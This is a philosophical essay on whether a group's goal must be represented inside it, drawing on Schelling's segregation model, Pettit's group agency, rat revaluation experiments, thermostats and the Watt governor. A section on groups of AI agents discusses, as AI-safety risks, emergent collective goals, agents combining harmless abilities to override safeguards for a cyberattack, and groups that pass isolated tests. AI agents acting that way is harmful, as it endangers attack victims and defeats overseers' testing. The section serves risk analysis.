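# Must a collective goal be represented? Prices, shared memories, messages and plans in groups of AI systems

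## Converging on an outcome and pursuing it

A collective goal is an outcome that a group works as a group to bring about, as when a search party tries to find a lost walker. Groups also produce outcomes they do not aim for. Savers can cause a depression, for example, and drivers can cause a traffic jam. Philosophers, economists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have wanted to tell the two cases apart. One proposal is that a system pursues an outcome only if something inside it represents that outcome and steers behaviour towards it. This fits a single person fairly well but is harder to apply to a group, which has no brain of its own to hold a goal.

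### An outcome at which nobody aims

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard example in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He scattered 138 pieces at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. Half the pieces were stars and half were zeros, which could stand for any two recognisable groups of people. Each piece has up to eight neighbours on the squares around it. It stays where it is if at least half of them are of its own kind. Otherwise, it moves to the nearest empty square where that would be true.

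A star moves if, for example, only two of its six neighbours are stars. The two stars it leaves behind each lose a neighbour of their own kind, and one of them may now have fewer than half of its neighbours like itself. Each zero next to the moved star's new square gains a neighbour of the other kind and may also fall below half. Any newly discontent pieces then move in turn, and this continues until every piece is content. Schelling did this by hand and told readers they could repeat it in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper.

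At the start, 53% of the average zero's neighbours were zeros and 46% of the average star's were stars. Of the 138 pieces, 43 were discontent. Schelling worked outwards from the centre of the board until no more pieces had to move. By then, five-sixths of the average zero's neighbours were zeros and four-fifths of the average star's were stars. The number of pieces with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. When he started again from the same scatter but worked from the upper left corner, the division was even sharper, and two-thirds of the pieces had no neighbour of the other kind.

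The pieces' demands did not require this. If every square were full, a checkerboard pattern would give each piece half its neighbours of its own kind, and so would a pattern of two-by-two blocks. The rule sets a minimum of one half, but the process exceeds it because each move concentrates like pieces in one place and can leave pieces elsewhere below the minimum. The size of the excess depends on the minimum. When the pieces demanded only about a third, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to one. When they demanded half, the ratio was four to one or more.

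The finished pattern is also a poor guide to the motives behind it. In one variant, each piece needed three neighbours of its own kind and was indifferent to the other kind, yet the board ended up about as divided as before. Schelling warned against supposing that an "unseen hand" had carried out some collective preference. He pointed out that depressions and inflation do not reflect any general desire for lower incomes or higher prices.

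Someone looking at a finished board can often draw borders around a star territory and a zero territory. Schelling did so to describe how densely each side had settled, but he noted that such a territory "enters no one's motivation". A move depends only on the squares around a piece and around its destination, and no piece or rule contains a description of the divided board.

The model shows that preferences alone could produce segregation, but not that they do, as *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) points out. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook page, goes further and denies that the model has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Schelling had set aside organised discrimination and economic sorting, and he allowed that both might matter more than individual choice. For the theory of collective goals,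 it matters only that such a system is possible.

A system converges on an outcome when its parts interact in a way that brings it to that outcome and keeps it nearby. This does not imply that the system aims for the outcome. Convergence can also survive disturbance. For example, if pieces that have sorted themselves into clusters are scattered again, they will form different clusters but sort to a similar degree. So returning to an outcome after a disturbance is not enough to show that a system has a goal.

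Goal pursuit is behaviour directed at an outcome, such that it would change in suitable ways if the means or the obstacles changed. One of Schelling's variants, with the pieces in a line and one kind in a small minority, shows how this differs from converging on an outcome. He limited how far a piece could travel, so that many of the minority could no longer reach a place where half their neighbours were like them, as the rule required. They would have been stuck, but Schelling changed the rule so that a piece with no satisfactory place in reach would move to one with three like neighbours out of eight. Clusters formed again and grew until every piece had the half that the original rule required. The pieces got round the obstacle only because someone outside the system had given them a new rule.

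### Many actions, one action, one agent

*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) gives an example of people who do aim at what they bring about together. Bathers on a beach see a child in danger in the water. Each of them wants to save the child, no one is able or willing to go in alone, and the obvious plan is to form a chain into the water. They form the chain in order to save the child. If it turned out to be too short, they would have a reason to try something else, unlike a stuck piece on Schelling's board, which stays where it is.

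Pettit does not conclude that the bathers form an agent. He imagines the same people with a life raft to hand, or on a hike where the child is stranded on a cliff edge that is giving way, and asks how the group would have acted. He argues that nothing in how the group is organised settles the answer, and that one could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would hit upon. The flexibility belongs to the individuals rather than to a shared procedure. A company, church or club, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do in new circumstances, and these continue as members come and leave.

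Pettit sorts groups into three levels. At the lowest level, many actions have a single effect. Schelling's board fits here, and Pettit also puts the competitive market here, though other writers might dispute this because prices are among the things proposed as holding a group's goal. At the middle level, many people perform a single action, as the bathers on the beach do. At the top level, many individuals make up a single agent, as in the company. Pettit and Schweikard, in *Joint actions and group agents*, explain the step from joint action to group agency by what the members achieve. People who act jointly may achieve any sort of result, but the members of a group agent have to construct a centre of attitudes and action that is tolerably consistent and rational.

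For Pettit, a system counts as an agent when it keeps pursuing its purposes across varied circumstances. He grants that a sunflower has a purpose of a kind when it turns with the sun, but the sun's changing angle is too slight a variation to make the plant an agent. A robot that sets fallen bottles and glasses upright on a table is a better candidate. It has to detect which objects are lying down and adjust its approach and grip to their size, shape, distance and direction. It needs information about its surroundings to do this, so Pettit holds that an agent acts on representations of its environment. He leaves it to intuition how much variation is enough, so the difference between the sunflower and the robot seems to be one of degree.

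The members of a group agent need not understand what they belong to. According to Pettit, ant colonies and beehives pursue discernible goals much as a single animal does, and they cope with changes in nesting sites, food sources and enemies, although each insect behaves more or less mechanically. He doubts that people could form a group agent this way, because they regard whatever they contribute to a group as their own action, for which others can hold them responsible. This reason is specific to people, so it does not rule out a group agent whose members are programs with no information about the whole.

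### Groups of AI agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, repeatedly chooses actions, uses tools such as a search engine or a code editor, and reads the results. Several agents can work on one task, sending each other messages or writing to the same files. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, engineers train several agents by trial and error in one environment and reward them for what they do separately or together. These agents don't have to use human language.

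Groups of either sort do not always settle on an outcome. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the example of Q-learning, a standard method by which an agent learns how much reward to expect from each action. For a single agent, the method converges on the best policy under modest conditions. For several agents whose interests partly conflict, it can cycle endlessly, because each agent is adapting to others that are adapting to it. Interaction can also produce an outcome that hardly anyone would choose. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost roughly a trillion dollars in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to one another. Later studies found that high-frequency trading programs had contributed to the crash but had not caused it. The programs could have contributed without jointly pursuing a crash.

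Philosophers' questions about groups enter AI safety through a worry about Pettit's top level. Hammond and colleagues list "emergent agency" among their seven risk factors, meaning that innocuous systems may, when combined, develop goals or capabilities quite unlike those of the parts. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) raises the possibility that several simpler agents might inadvertently form a collective agent whose goals differ from those of every member. Hammond and colleagues also point out that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation. Every member could pass such tests even if the group had a goal that none of them had individually.

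The right remedy for a harmful outcome depends on whether a group is converging on it or pursuing it. Jørgensen and colleagues mention two harms that a group of AI agents might cause. Individually rational agents might exhaust a shared resource under competitive pressure, or agents might combine individually harmless abilities to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Exhausting the resource looks like convergence, and a quota might be enough to stop it. But if a group is pursuing a cyberattack, it will probably look for another route when one is closed.

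A group that converges on an outcome does not begin to pursue it as a goal just because its members use a language model. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) replaces one local classification rule in Schelling's segregation model with a language model and keeps the movement rule. *Eco3S* (2026), a framework for simulating societies with language-model agents, also reruns Schelling's model. In that rerun, an index that runs from 0 for an even mixture to 1 for complete separation rose from 0.29 to 0.74, and the share of like neighbours rose from 0.53 to 0.75. The simulated residents still move when too few of their neighbours are similar. Language models have very probably been trained on accounts of Schelling's result, so in one sense the system may well contain a description of the divided town, but that description does not determine when the residents move.

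### The representation criterion

A representation here is a state that stands for something, that can be wrong or unfulfilled, and that a system uses because of what it stands for. A mission statement that guides no one fails the last condition. A goal representation stands for an outcome that the system works to bring about, rather than for how things already are. The representation criterion is the claim that a system pursues an outcome only if it contains a goal representation of that outcome.

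This asks for more than Pettit's flexibility does. His robot needs some state that registers where the bottle is lying. It is a separate question whether the robot also needs a state that represents the bottle upright, or whether wiring that turns each view of a fallen bottle into the right movement would be enough. Jørgensen and colleagues do not impose the extra requirement. On their behavioural view, a group counts as a collective agent when we can successfully predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed.

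Neither Schelling's board nor the beach can show whether a collective goal must be represented. The board has no representation of the divided pattern and no flexibility, so either lack could explain why it doesn't pursue anything. The bathers are flexible, but they all have the rescue in mind. A better test would be a group that changes its means to reach an outcome that no member represents. An ant colony may be such a group, and a group of AI agents might be.

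The no-member condition requires that no member represent the outcome, because if even one member represents it and directs the rest, the goal may simply be that member's. Pettit makes a similar point about a group under a dictator, which one might describe as a single person who has got others to pursue his or her desires.

Does pursuing a goal require a representation of it, and if so, can a group have a representation that its members lack? If pursuit requires no representation, an investigator can look for collective goals in behaviour alone. If it requires one and only members can supply it, any goal the group has is represented in at least one member. But if a group can have a representation of its own, the investigator also has to examine what passes between members: the prices at which they trade, the memories they share, the messages they send and the plans they write.

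## What it takes to represent an outcome as a goal

Psychologists who study animal learning have long tried to tell whether a rat presses a lever to get food or only because the lever has come to trigger pressing. The two kinds of pressing can look identical. The experiments that distinguish them give the representation criterion its most precise form, because they show what an animal can do with a representation of an outcome that it can't do with a learned reaction.

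### Belief and desire in a rat

In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a strict standard for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. As they restate it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), such an explanation is justified only if experiments show that the action comes from the rational interaction of a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action causes it. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, a set of philosophy lecture notes, quotes a later, more technical definition by Dickinson. Under that definition, a goal-directed action depends on a representation of the causal relationship between action and outcome and a representation of the outcome's current value to the animal.

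The word "current" separates goal-directed actions from habits. A habit is a connection between a stimulus and a response. Each reward strengthens the connection, until the stimulus alone triggers the response. Its strength depends on what was rewarding in the past, not on what the animal wants now. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) gives the example of switching on a light. Someone may do it because they need light to read, or automatically on entering a dark room. If it is automatic, they may keep doing it after the switch has broken.

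The revaluation test uses this difference. An experimenter changes how much an outcome is worth to an animal and checks whether its behaviour changes before it meets the outcome again. Gershman, Markman and Otto describe the classic case, which Adams published in 1982, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*. Adams trained rats to press a lever for sucrose, then separately paired the sucrose with illness. When the rats returned to the lever, they stopped pressing. The lever no longer delivered sucrose, so that the rats could not learn by tasting it again. They had also never fallen ill after a press, so a theory in which rewards simply strengthen responses predicts no change. To stop, the rats had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had since learned about sucrose.

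*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) reports that Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500. After the food was devalued, the rats trained with 100 presses pressed less, but those trained with 500 pressed as much as similarly trained rats whose food had kept its value.

A rat might also stop pressing because illness had made it dislike everything in the cage. Adams and Dickinson addressed this in 1981 by giving rats two kinds of food, one earned by pressing and one delivered whatever they did. The rats pressed less when the experimenters devalued the earned food than when they devalued the free food, so the effect depended on what the lever had produced. *Actions and Habits* (2018) generalises this, arguing that revaluation tests for the desire for the outcome, but that the belief criterion also requires the effect to depend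 on the relation between the action and its outcome.

The rats might also have kept pressing because they never came to dislike the food. Nelson describes an experiment, reported by Adams in 1980, that provides evidence against this explanation. Rats had one session in which every press earned a sucrose pellet, then four half-hour sessions in which pellets became available at varying intervals of about a minute. After the pellets were paired with illness, these rats pressed as much as the other rats in a test without reward. When the lever delivered pellets again, they pressed less than the others. They had come to dislike the sucrose, but this didn't affect their pressing until they encountered it again.

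### What long training changes

Sensitivity to an outcome's value depends on more than the number of rewarded presses. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats pressed levers for sucrose solution or grain pellets, and each trial began when a lever slid into the cage. After one session, they pressed less for a food they had just eaten their fill of. The study reports that they then rapidly became insensitive to this loss of value, and its title points to the lever's arrival as a cue that promotes the insensitivity.

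Having a choice has the opposite effect. Klossek and colleagues trained 42 children aged three and four to touch two butterfly icons on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. Half the children always saw both icons and could choose between them, while the other half saw one icon at a time. Both groups watched about ten clips of each cartoon. The experimenters then made one cartoon boring by playing its three clips five times each, and gave the children a minute with both icons, which no longer played clips. Children who had been able to choose during training preferred the icon for the other cartoon, but those who had seen one icon at a time showed no such preference.

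One explanation, which Adams suggested and Holland later developed, is that long training makes the representation of the outcome less detailed. The rat still represents an outcome, but only as something good, and no longer as the taste of sucrose. Making sucrose unpleasant would then have no effect, because nothing that controls the pressing represents sucrose in particular. Experience of several different outcomes ought to preserve the detail, yet the children who saw one icon at a time had experienced both cartoons and were still insensitive. Kosaki and Dickinson had found much the same in rats. *Actions and Habits* instead proposes that the change is in the animal's belief that its action works. That belief depends on how closely the rate of acting and the rate of reward have varied together in the animal's experience. The paper's simulation accounts for the effects of both long training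 and choice. An animal that responds steadily and collects steady rewards sees little variation in either, so it may still want the outcome but no longer act on a belief about how to get it.

### Where the revaluation test can mislead

An animal can fail the test even though it has both the belief and the desire. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of an experimenter who switches rats from hunger to thirst, expecting this to change how much they want a sugar solution. The rats' behaviour doesn't change unless they have previously had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Until then, they seem not to have learned what the solution is worth to them when thirsty. The experimenter would have failed to change the rats' desire and might wrongly conclude that they were acting out of habit. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected that no single experiment can settle whether an animal has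 a given belief. Heyes and Dickinson agree but reply that some results must be able to count against such explanations, or people could explain even a sunflower's turning by its beliefs.

Passing the test can also mislead us about when a system uses its representation of the outcome. Gershman and colleagues compare two methods of reinforcement learning. A model-free system keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action in each situation, and picks the action with the highest entry. A model-based system learns what leads to what and works out the consequences of its options. In a design called DYNA, the system makes every choice from a model-free table, but between choices it uses a model to generate imagined experiences and updates the table from them. Such a system can respond to a change in an outcome's value without consulting a representation of the outcome when it acts.

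Their experiments with people suggest that this happens. In the first, 119 students learned that button A led to one screen and button B to another, and then that A gave a larger reward at the first step. Later, starting directly from the second screens, they found much larger rewards on the one that B led to. They then returned to the first choice, where only the first step counted. A model-free table should have kept their preference for A because they had never gone from B to the large rewards, and straightforward planning should have kept it because those rewards no longer mattered. DYNA predicts a shift towards B, which fitted the students' choices better. The shift was smaller when they had to do a second, demanding task while learning about the large rewards. Gershman and colleagues allow that other versions of the two simple methods might also fit. If the DYNA explanation is right,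 the representation criterion has to cover goal representations that shape a system's behaviour in advance, as well as those it consults when it acts.

The belief half of the standard needs its own test. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because it had learned that the signal meant food was coming. They then arranged for pecking to cancel the food. The pigeon pecked, got nothing and eventually stopped. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Each time, getting food by not pecking led the bird to peck again, so it can't have been acting on a correct belief about what its pecking did.

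Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks Dickinson's standard is too strict about learning. He accepts that a creature with beliefs and desires must probably be able to learn something, but doubts that it must be able to learn which of its actions causes which reward. The representation criterion uses only the desire part of Dickinson's standard, and leaves open whether the system must also represent what would bring the outcome about.

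### Explicit and implicit goals

Philosophers of biology call goal-directedness explicit when it involves a representation of the goal. Implicit goal-directedness depends on how a system behaves and responds to disturbance, whether or not it represents the goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whom Okasha discusses, looked for two such patterns of behavior. A system has plasticity if it can reach the same end by different pathways and from different starting points. It has persistence if internal adjustments keep it on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's example, the body's regulation of water in the blood, has both.

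Flexible behaviour can make an implicit goal look explicit. Portia spiders, which hunt other spiders, will take a detour round an obstacle even when they lose sight of their prey. They seem to study the ground first, as if planning a route. Okasha recounts experiments showing that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision. In its usual surroundings, this rule takes it to the prey by the most direct route. The experiments found no plan that included reaching the prey.

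A system can also contain representations without representing its goal. A card listing the turns from a station to a hospital represents a route. If a road is closed, a driver who has only the card is stuck, but one who knows the destination is the hospital can look for another way. A thermometer reading represents a room's current temperature, not a target temperature. So an investigator who finds a representation inside a system still has to work out whether it represents the outcome, the route or the current situation.

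### What makes a state a representation

An observer can treat almost anything as standing for something else. A botanist can learn about past summers from tree rings, but the tree doesn't use them as a record. The philosopher William Ramsey argues that a theory that describes a state as a representation must explain what the state does in the system that makes it one, rather than just another link in a chain of causes. He calls this the job description challenge. Heyes and Dickinson similarly argue that a bee's "cognitive map" has content for the bee, as opposed to the scientist, only if it can control behaviour that makes sense given what the map is supposed to stand for. They would look for this behaviour in unusual situations, because evolution will have made even a mindless reaction look sensible in familiar ones.

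Teleosemantics, an influential answer to Ramsey's challenge, explains content by biological function. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates it with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the eagle call, they look up. The call means "eagle" because looking up is the appropriate response to an eagle. Its meaning depends on how hearers use it, not on what usually causes it. Even if monkeys often give the call when they see a cloud or an aeroplane, those calls are mistakes, because the call helps the monkeys survive only when there really is an eagle. Papineau extends the account to states inside a single animal, where one part of the brain produces a signal and another acts on it.

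Nicholas Shea, whose work Okasha cites as progress on this question, has a related view. He holds that a state's content depends on which of its relations to the world the system uses to carry out its tasks. Both accounts tie content to use and allow for error.

Papineau deals mainly with states that present something as true, such as beliefs and perceptions, but he also discusses desires, whose function is to achieve particular results. A desire for water has the specific function of getting water into the body. It has fulfilled that function once the person drinks, even if a diseased stomach prevents the water from doing them any good. Defining a desire's content by its specific function keeps that content fairly definite. Otherwise, every desire would have the same content, survival and reproduction, because all desires evolved by contributing to them.

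Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world and is at fault when it doesn't, whereas an unmet desire requires the world to change. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If "butter" is written on both the list and the detective's record but the basket contains margarine, the detective can fix the mistake by correcting his record, while the shopper has to change what is in the basket. Papineau gives an example in which an animal satisfies its desire even though its belief is false. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and happens to find a pool on the way.

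### Four conditions, and a thermostat

These sources suggest four conditions for a goal representation. The list is a synthesis, and no single author gives it in this form.

1. The state stands for a definite outcome, because of how the system uses it.
2. The outcome may fail to obtain while the state still stands for it.
3. The gap between the outcome and the present situation steers the system's behaviour.
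4. Editing the state, with all else fixed, changes which outcome the system pursues.

The need for a definite outcome comes from theories of content, and the overtrained rat shows why it matters. Okasha gives the example of a salmon heading for the stream where it was born after the stream has dried up. The salmon can't reach its goal, so the goal can't be explained as whatever its behaviour in fact leads to. Okasha also writes that one way for a system to produce goal-directed behaviour is to compare an inner state that represents the goal with its actual state, then change the actual state to close the gap.

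The editing test is related to the revaluation test, but it replaces one outcome with another instead of changing how much an outcome is worth. It is hard to change a rat's desire for sucrose into a desire for grain, but in a machine such an edit may only require typing a new number.

To pass the editing test, a system has to pursue the outcome that the edited state now represents. A change in behaviour after the edit is not enough. For example, each piece on Schelling's board requires a minimum share of neighbours of its own kind, and raising that minimum makes the board more divided. But the minimum applies only to each piece's surroundings. It doesn't represent the resulting board, which is far more divided than the minimum requires.

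Changing a system's report of how things are can affect where the system ends up, just as changing its goal can. If someone makes a heating system's thermometer read three degrees too high, the room will settle three degrees too cold. The report and the goal differ in direction of fit. If a single reading is false, the next measurement of the room corrects it, but if someone changes the target temperature, the target stays as it is and the room changes to match.

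A thermostat is the hard case because it seems to meet all four conditions but is far too simple to have a mind. In an old-fashioned model, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, until it touches a contact and switches on the heating. Turning the dial moves the contact. If the dial is at 20°C and the heating fails, the setting stays the same even when the room drops to 12°C, so the outcome can fail to occur. The distance between the strip and the contact determines whether the heating comes on, and turning the dial to 17°C makes the thermostat keep the room at 17°C. A marble in a bowl also ends up in a predictable place, the bottom, and reshaping the bowl would change that place. But the bowl has no part that registers where the marble is, as the strip registers the room's temperature, and no part that stands for where the marble should be, as the contact's position stands for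 the temperature someone set.

It is less clear whether the setting stands for a room at 20°C, a strip at 20°C or comfortable occupants. Papineau's point about specific jobs counts against comfort, since the thermostat has done its job even if an occupant has a fever and feels cold. If someone puts a candle under the strip, the strip stays warm, the heating stays off and the room gets cold. Most people would say that the candle had fooled the thermostat, which makes sense only if the setting stands for the temperature of the room. That reading depends on what the designer built the device to do, since a thermostat has no evolutionary history to give it a function.

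Ramsey's challenge applies here too, because an engineer could explain every movement of the strip and switch without saying that anything stands for anything. The same may be true in principle of the neurons in a rat. Talking about representation is still useful in both cases, because it lets us explain what counts as failure and predict what an edit will do. So it seems reasonable to count the setting as the simplest kind of goal representation.

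The thermostat falls far short of Heyes and Dickinson's standard. Suppose an electrician connects it to a cooler by mistake. When the room is cold, the strip touches the contact and turns on the cooler, which makes the room colder and keeps the cooler running. The thermostat cannot represent what its switch does, so it cannot learn that switching on now makes the room colder. The only way to make 20°C worth less to it is to turn the dial, so for a thermostat revaluation and editing are the same operation. A system can therefore have a state that functions as a desire without any belief about how to satisfy it, although philosophers disagree about whether pursuing a goal requires even such a state.

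## Arguments that a goal must be represented, and the replies

A thermostat's setting may be a simple representation of its goal, but that does not show that every system with a goal must represent it. The main arguments that every such system must do so are based on goals that are never achieved, marbles that would otherwise seem to have goals, and the ability of people and animals to find new ways of getting what they want.

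### Goals that never come about

A migrating bird may aim for something that will never happen, such as breeding at a site that climate change has ruined. Even if the bird will succeed, the outcome is still in the future while it is flying, and a later event can't cause an earlier one. So something in the present must direct the flight. The argument from absent goals concludes that this must be a representation of the outcome.

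Christian Wolff coined "teleology" in 1728 for the study of the ends or purposes of things (*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, 1990). In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought the idea had fallen into disrepute chiefly because people took it to require causes that come after their effects. They wanted to keep the concept of purpose and drop that requirement.

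Rosenblueth and colleagues give the example of a machine built to hit a moving light. The light's direction and intensity steer the machine, and if it drifts off course, the change in the light turns it back. This is negative feedback, in which a system's remaining error controls what it does next. Everything that steers the machine exists in the present. They wrote that attaining a goal requires "some signals from the goal", but "the goal" could mean either the lamp or the collision with it. Only the lamp can send signals, because the collision hasn't happened yet. The machine doesn't need to represent the collision because its wiring turns it towards light. Without a lamp, though, there are no signals, and it becomes unclear what the machine's goal is.

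In 1950, the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked Rosenblueth and Wiener's definition of behaviour, their distinction between purposeful and purposeless behaviour, and their claim that a system may reach a final condition. They replied that he seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. Israel Scheffler later raised the problem of missing targets against a related theory. In his example, which Tugby (2024) discusses in *The property of goal-directedness*, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole but nothing comes out. Its crouching is consistent with trying to catch either a mouse or a bird. A theory that identifies goals by past successes has trouble identifying the cat's goal if the cat never succeeds.

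Tugby shows how the obvious repair, asking what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, can go wrong. The cat's owner might offer it salmon at the same moment, and the cat would then ignore the mouse it had been waiting for. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it isn't crouching there for cream. Specifying that nothing must get in the cat's way would make the definition trivial if an obstacle is just whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse.

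A representation would settle what the cat is waiting for, because the cat is waiting for a mouse if it represents catching one. Tugby considers this option but objects that it is hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally have inner representations. The thermostat weakens his objection, since its setting seems to be such a representation. The objection still applies to the light-seeking machine, which has no similar setting.

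Rosenblueth and colleagues come close to the representational view when they discuss people. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water, they argue, selects a purpose rather than a set of muscle movements. They describe patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. When these patients lift a glass, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Their purpose is clear even though they never drink.

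Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, offers a way to explain behaviour by its goal without saying that a later event causes an earlier one. An animal's situation and build may make it true now that it will soon eat if it climbs. If the animal reliably climbs when climbing would lead to food, and kills when killing would, then eating is its goal. This account covers future goals but not unreachable ones. No flight would let the bird breed at the ruined site, so the bird has no present property of the kind Bennett describes. One could say that the bird mistakes the flight for a way to breed there, but that brings in a representation, though of the means rather than the goal.

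Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain the bird's flight differently, by treating goals as attractors, which are states or patterns that a system tends to move towards from a range of starting points. On their account, the bird's established patterns of movement and navigation still draw it to the old site. They explain in the same way why a musician trains in the hope of playing at a famous hall that has since been demolished. This explanation works better for the bird, whose habits could have formed when the site was good. If the musician has never played at the hall, no such habit can explain why the training is for that hall in particular, so some state of the musician has to single it out.

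Tugby explores another possibility, that having a goal is a real property of a system, like fragility. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and its fragility doesn't require a representation of breaking. In the same way, a system could be directed at an outcome that never occurs. Tugby's *Teleology* develops this idea into a theory on which goal-directedness is an irreducible feature of the world. The theory still has to explain why the cat has a goal and the glass does not.

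So the argument is right that something in the present must direct behaviour, but a habit or wiring could do that. It supports representation most strongly when the outcome is specific and absent, and nothing in the system's history or surroundings singles it out.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any point on the side, and it rolls back if pushed away. It would be odd to say that the marble has the goal of reaching the bottom. According to the argument from overbreadth, we would have to say this without the representation criterion. The criterion does exclude the marble, but this supports it only if no other condition is as good at separating things that have goals from things that don't.

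The main alternative, the systems approach that Nagel and Gerd Sommerhoff helped develop, identifies goals by plasticity and persistence. Bedau points out in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble has both. Nagel had conceded that if such cases counted, nearly every process would have a goal and the concept would be useless.

Sommerhoff and Nagel therefore added that a system's response must in some sense be independent of what prompts it. Nagel illustrated this with the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. Two weighted arms spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and open the valve. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the spread of the arms. The connection between speed and spread therefore depends on how the engine is built,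 as well as on the laws of nature. The marble's return, by contrast, may seem to follow from gravity alone.

Bedau replies that one can take the bowl apart too. Once someone smashes it, nothing brings the marble back, so its return also depended on how the system was built. He then shows that other conditions fail:

- Requiring at least two independent variables excludes the simple marble, but not a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature.
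- Requiring two independent restoring forces excludes the rubber-band pendulum, but not a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet.
- Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but also the regulation of water in the blood. The kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood, not to one another.
- Requiring disturbing and restoring forces to be independent excludes most systems that do have goals, because they work by matching one force to the other.
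- Requiring a complicated causal connection between the forces still admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bedau thinks the marble lacks value, not complexity. A woodpecker's hunt for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and the governor benefits the people who use the engine, but the marble's return need not benefit anything. If people used the marble and bowl to test whether a surface was stable, its movements would become part of their pursuit of a goal. Bedau accepts that his proposal needs to be clarified and qualified. One difficulty is a case Tugby takes from Rosenblueth and Wiener, in which a weapon hunts innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions. The weapon seems to pursue its victims even if this benefits no one. Value also explains little about flexibility, since the marble moves in exactly the same way when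 people use it as an instrument.

Implicit goal-directedness is another rival to the criterion. On this theory, having a goal is a causal pattern in behaviour, whether or not evolution selected the behaviour for its results. The Portia spider's detours could count as goal-directed, even though the spider follows a simple visual rule. But if converging on a result despite disturbance is enough, the marble has a goal too. A defender of the theory can exclude the marble by requiring the system's responses to fit together in some further way, but must then specify this requirement so that it still excludes Bedau's pendulums.

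McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, accept that the marble has a goal, but only to a very low degree. On their account, a thing is goal-directed when a larger structure around it, which they call a field, guides it. Gravity guides a ball in a bowl, and the light of the Milky Way guides a dung beetle rolling its dung away from rivals. The beetle is goal-directed to a much higher degree because it contains many layers of nested systems, while the ball in the bowl has no relevant internal structure. This partly answers Nagel's worry, because the concept still distinguishes between things even if it applies to nearly all of them, but it doesn't establish where pursuit of a goal begins.

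We could instead exclude the marble because it can't get round obstacles. Suppose someone glues a ridge around the inside of the bowl and places the marble just above it. The marble will stay there, although a small push upwards would take it over the ridge and down to the bottom. A woodpecker could go round an obstacle. But a thermostat is no more flexible than the marble. If its heater breaks, it will keep switching the heater on and never close a window. The spider is flexible without representing its goal, while the thermostat seems to represent its goal but has almost no flexibility. So the marble gives us no reason to choose representation over flexibility as the mark of a goal.

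### Untried routes

The argument from new means appeals to flexibility. When the usual road is closed, a driver who knows the destination can take one they have never used. Habit can't explain that choice, so the driver seems to need a state that stands for the destination. McShea and Babcock give an everyday case. One of them pictures his front yard free of pine cones and goes out to clear it. A snack and a text message interrupt him, but he still intends to clear the yard. Some theorists have tried to prove mathematical versions of the argument, which use how well a system regulates its surroundings to infer that it contains a model.

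However, a system can take a new path without using a new means. McShea and Babcock point out that a bacterium can enter a food gradient at any point and will move, on average, towards more food. It may take a path that no bacterium has taken before, but it uses the same mechanism for climbing gradients every time. The argument is more persuasive when a system turns to a different kind of action, as when someone who can't get through a door telephones a person inside.

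In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the Watt governor to challenge the idea that intelligent control requires representation. An engineer could build a device that measured an engine's speed, compared it with a target and calculated how far to move the valve, but the governor keeps the engine steady without these steps. Van Gelder argued that the angle of the governor's arms doesn't represent the engine's speed, because the arms and the engine continuously affect each other. William Bechtel later replied that it does, because the angle carries information about the speed to the valve.

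Even if Bechtel is right, the angle of the arms would represent the engine's current speed rather than a goal. The linkage between the arms and the valve is a better candidate, because adjusting it changes the speed at which the engine settles, but it does not fix a single speed. Under a heavier load, the engine needs more steam and the arms have to hang lower to supply it, so the engine settles at a slower speed. The governor is therefore a better example of control without a goal representation than the thermostat is. But it is not an example of finding new means, because if the valve jams, the arms rise and fall with no effect on the engine.

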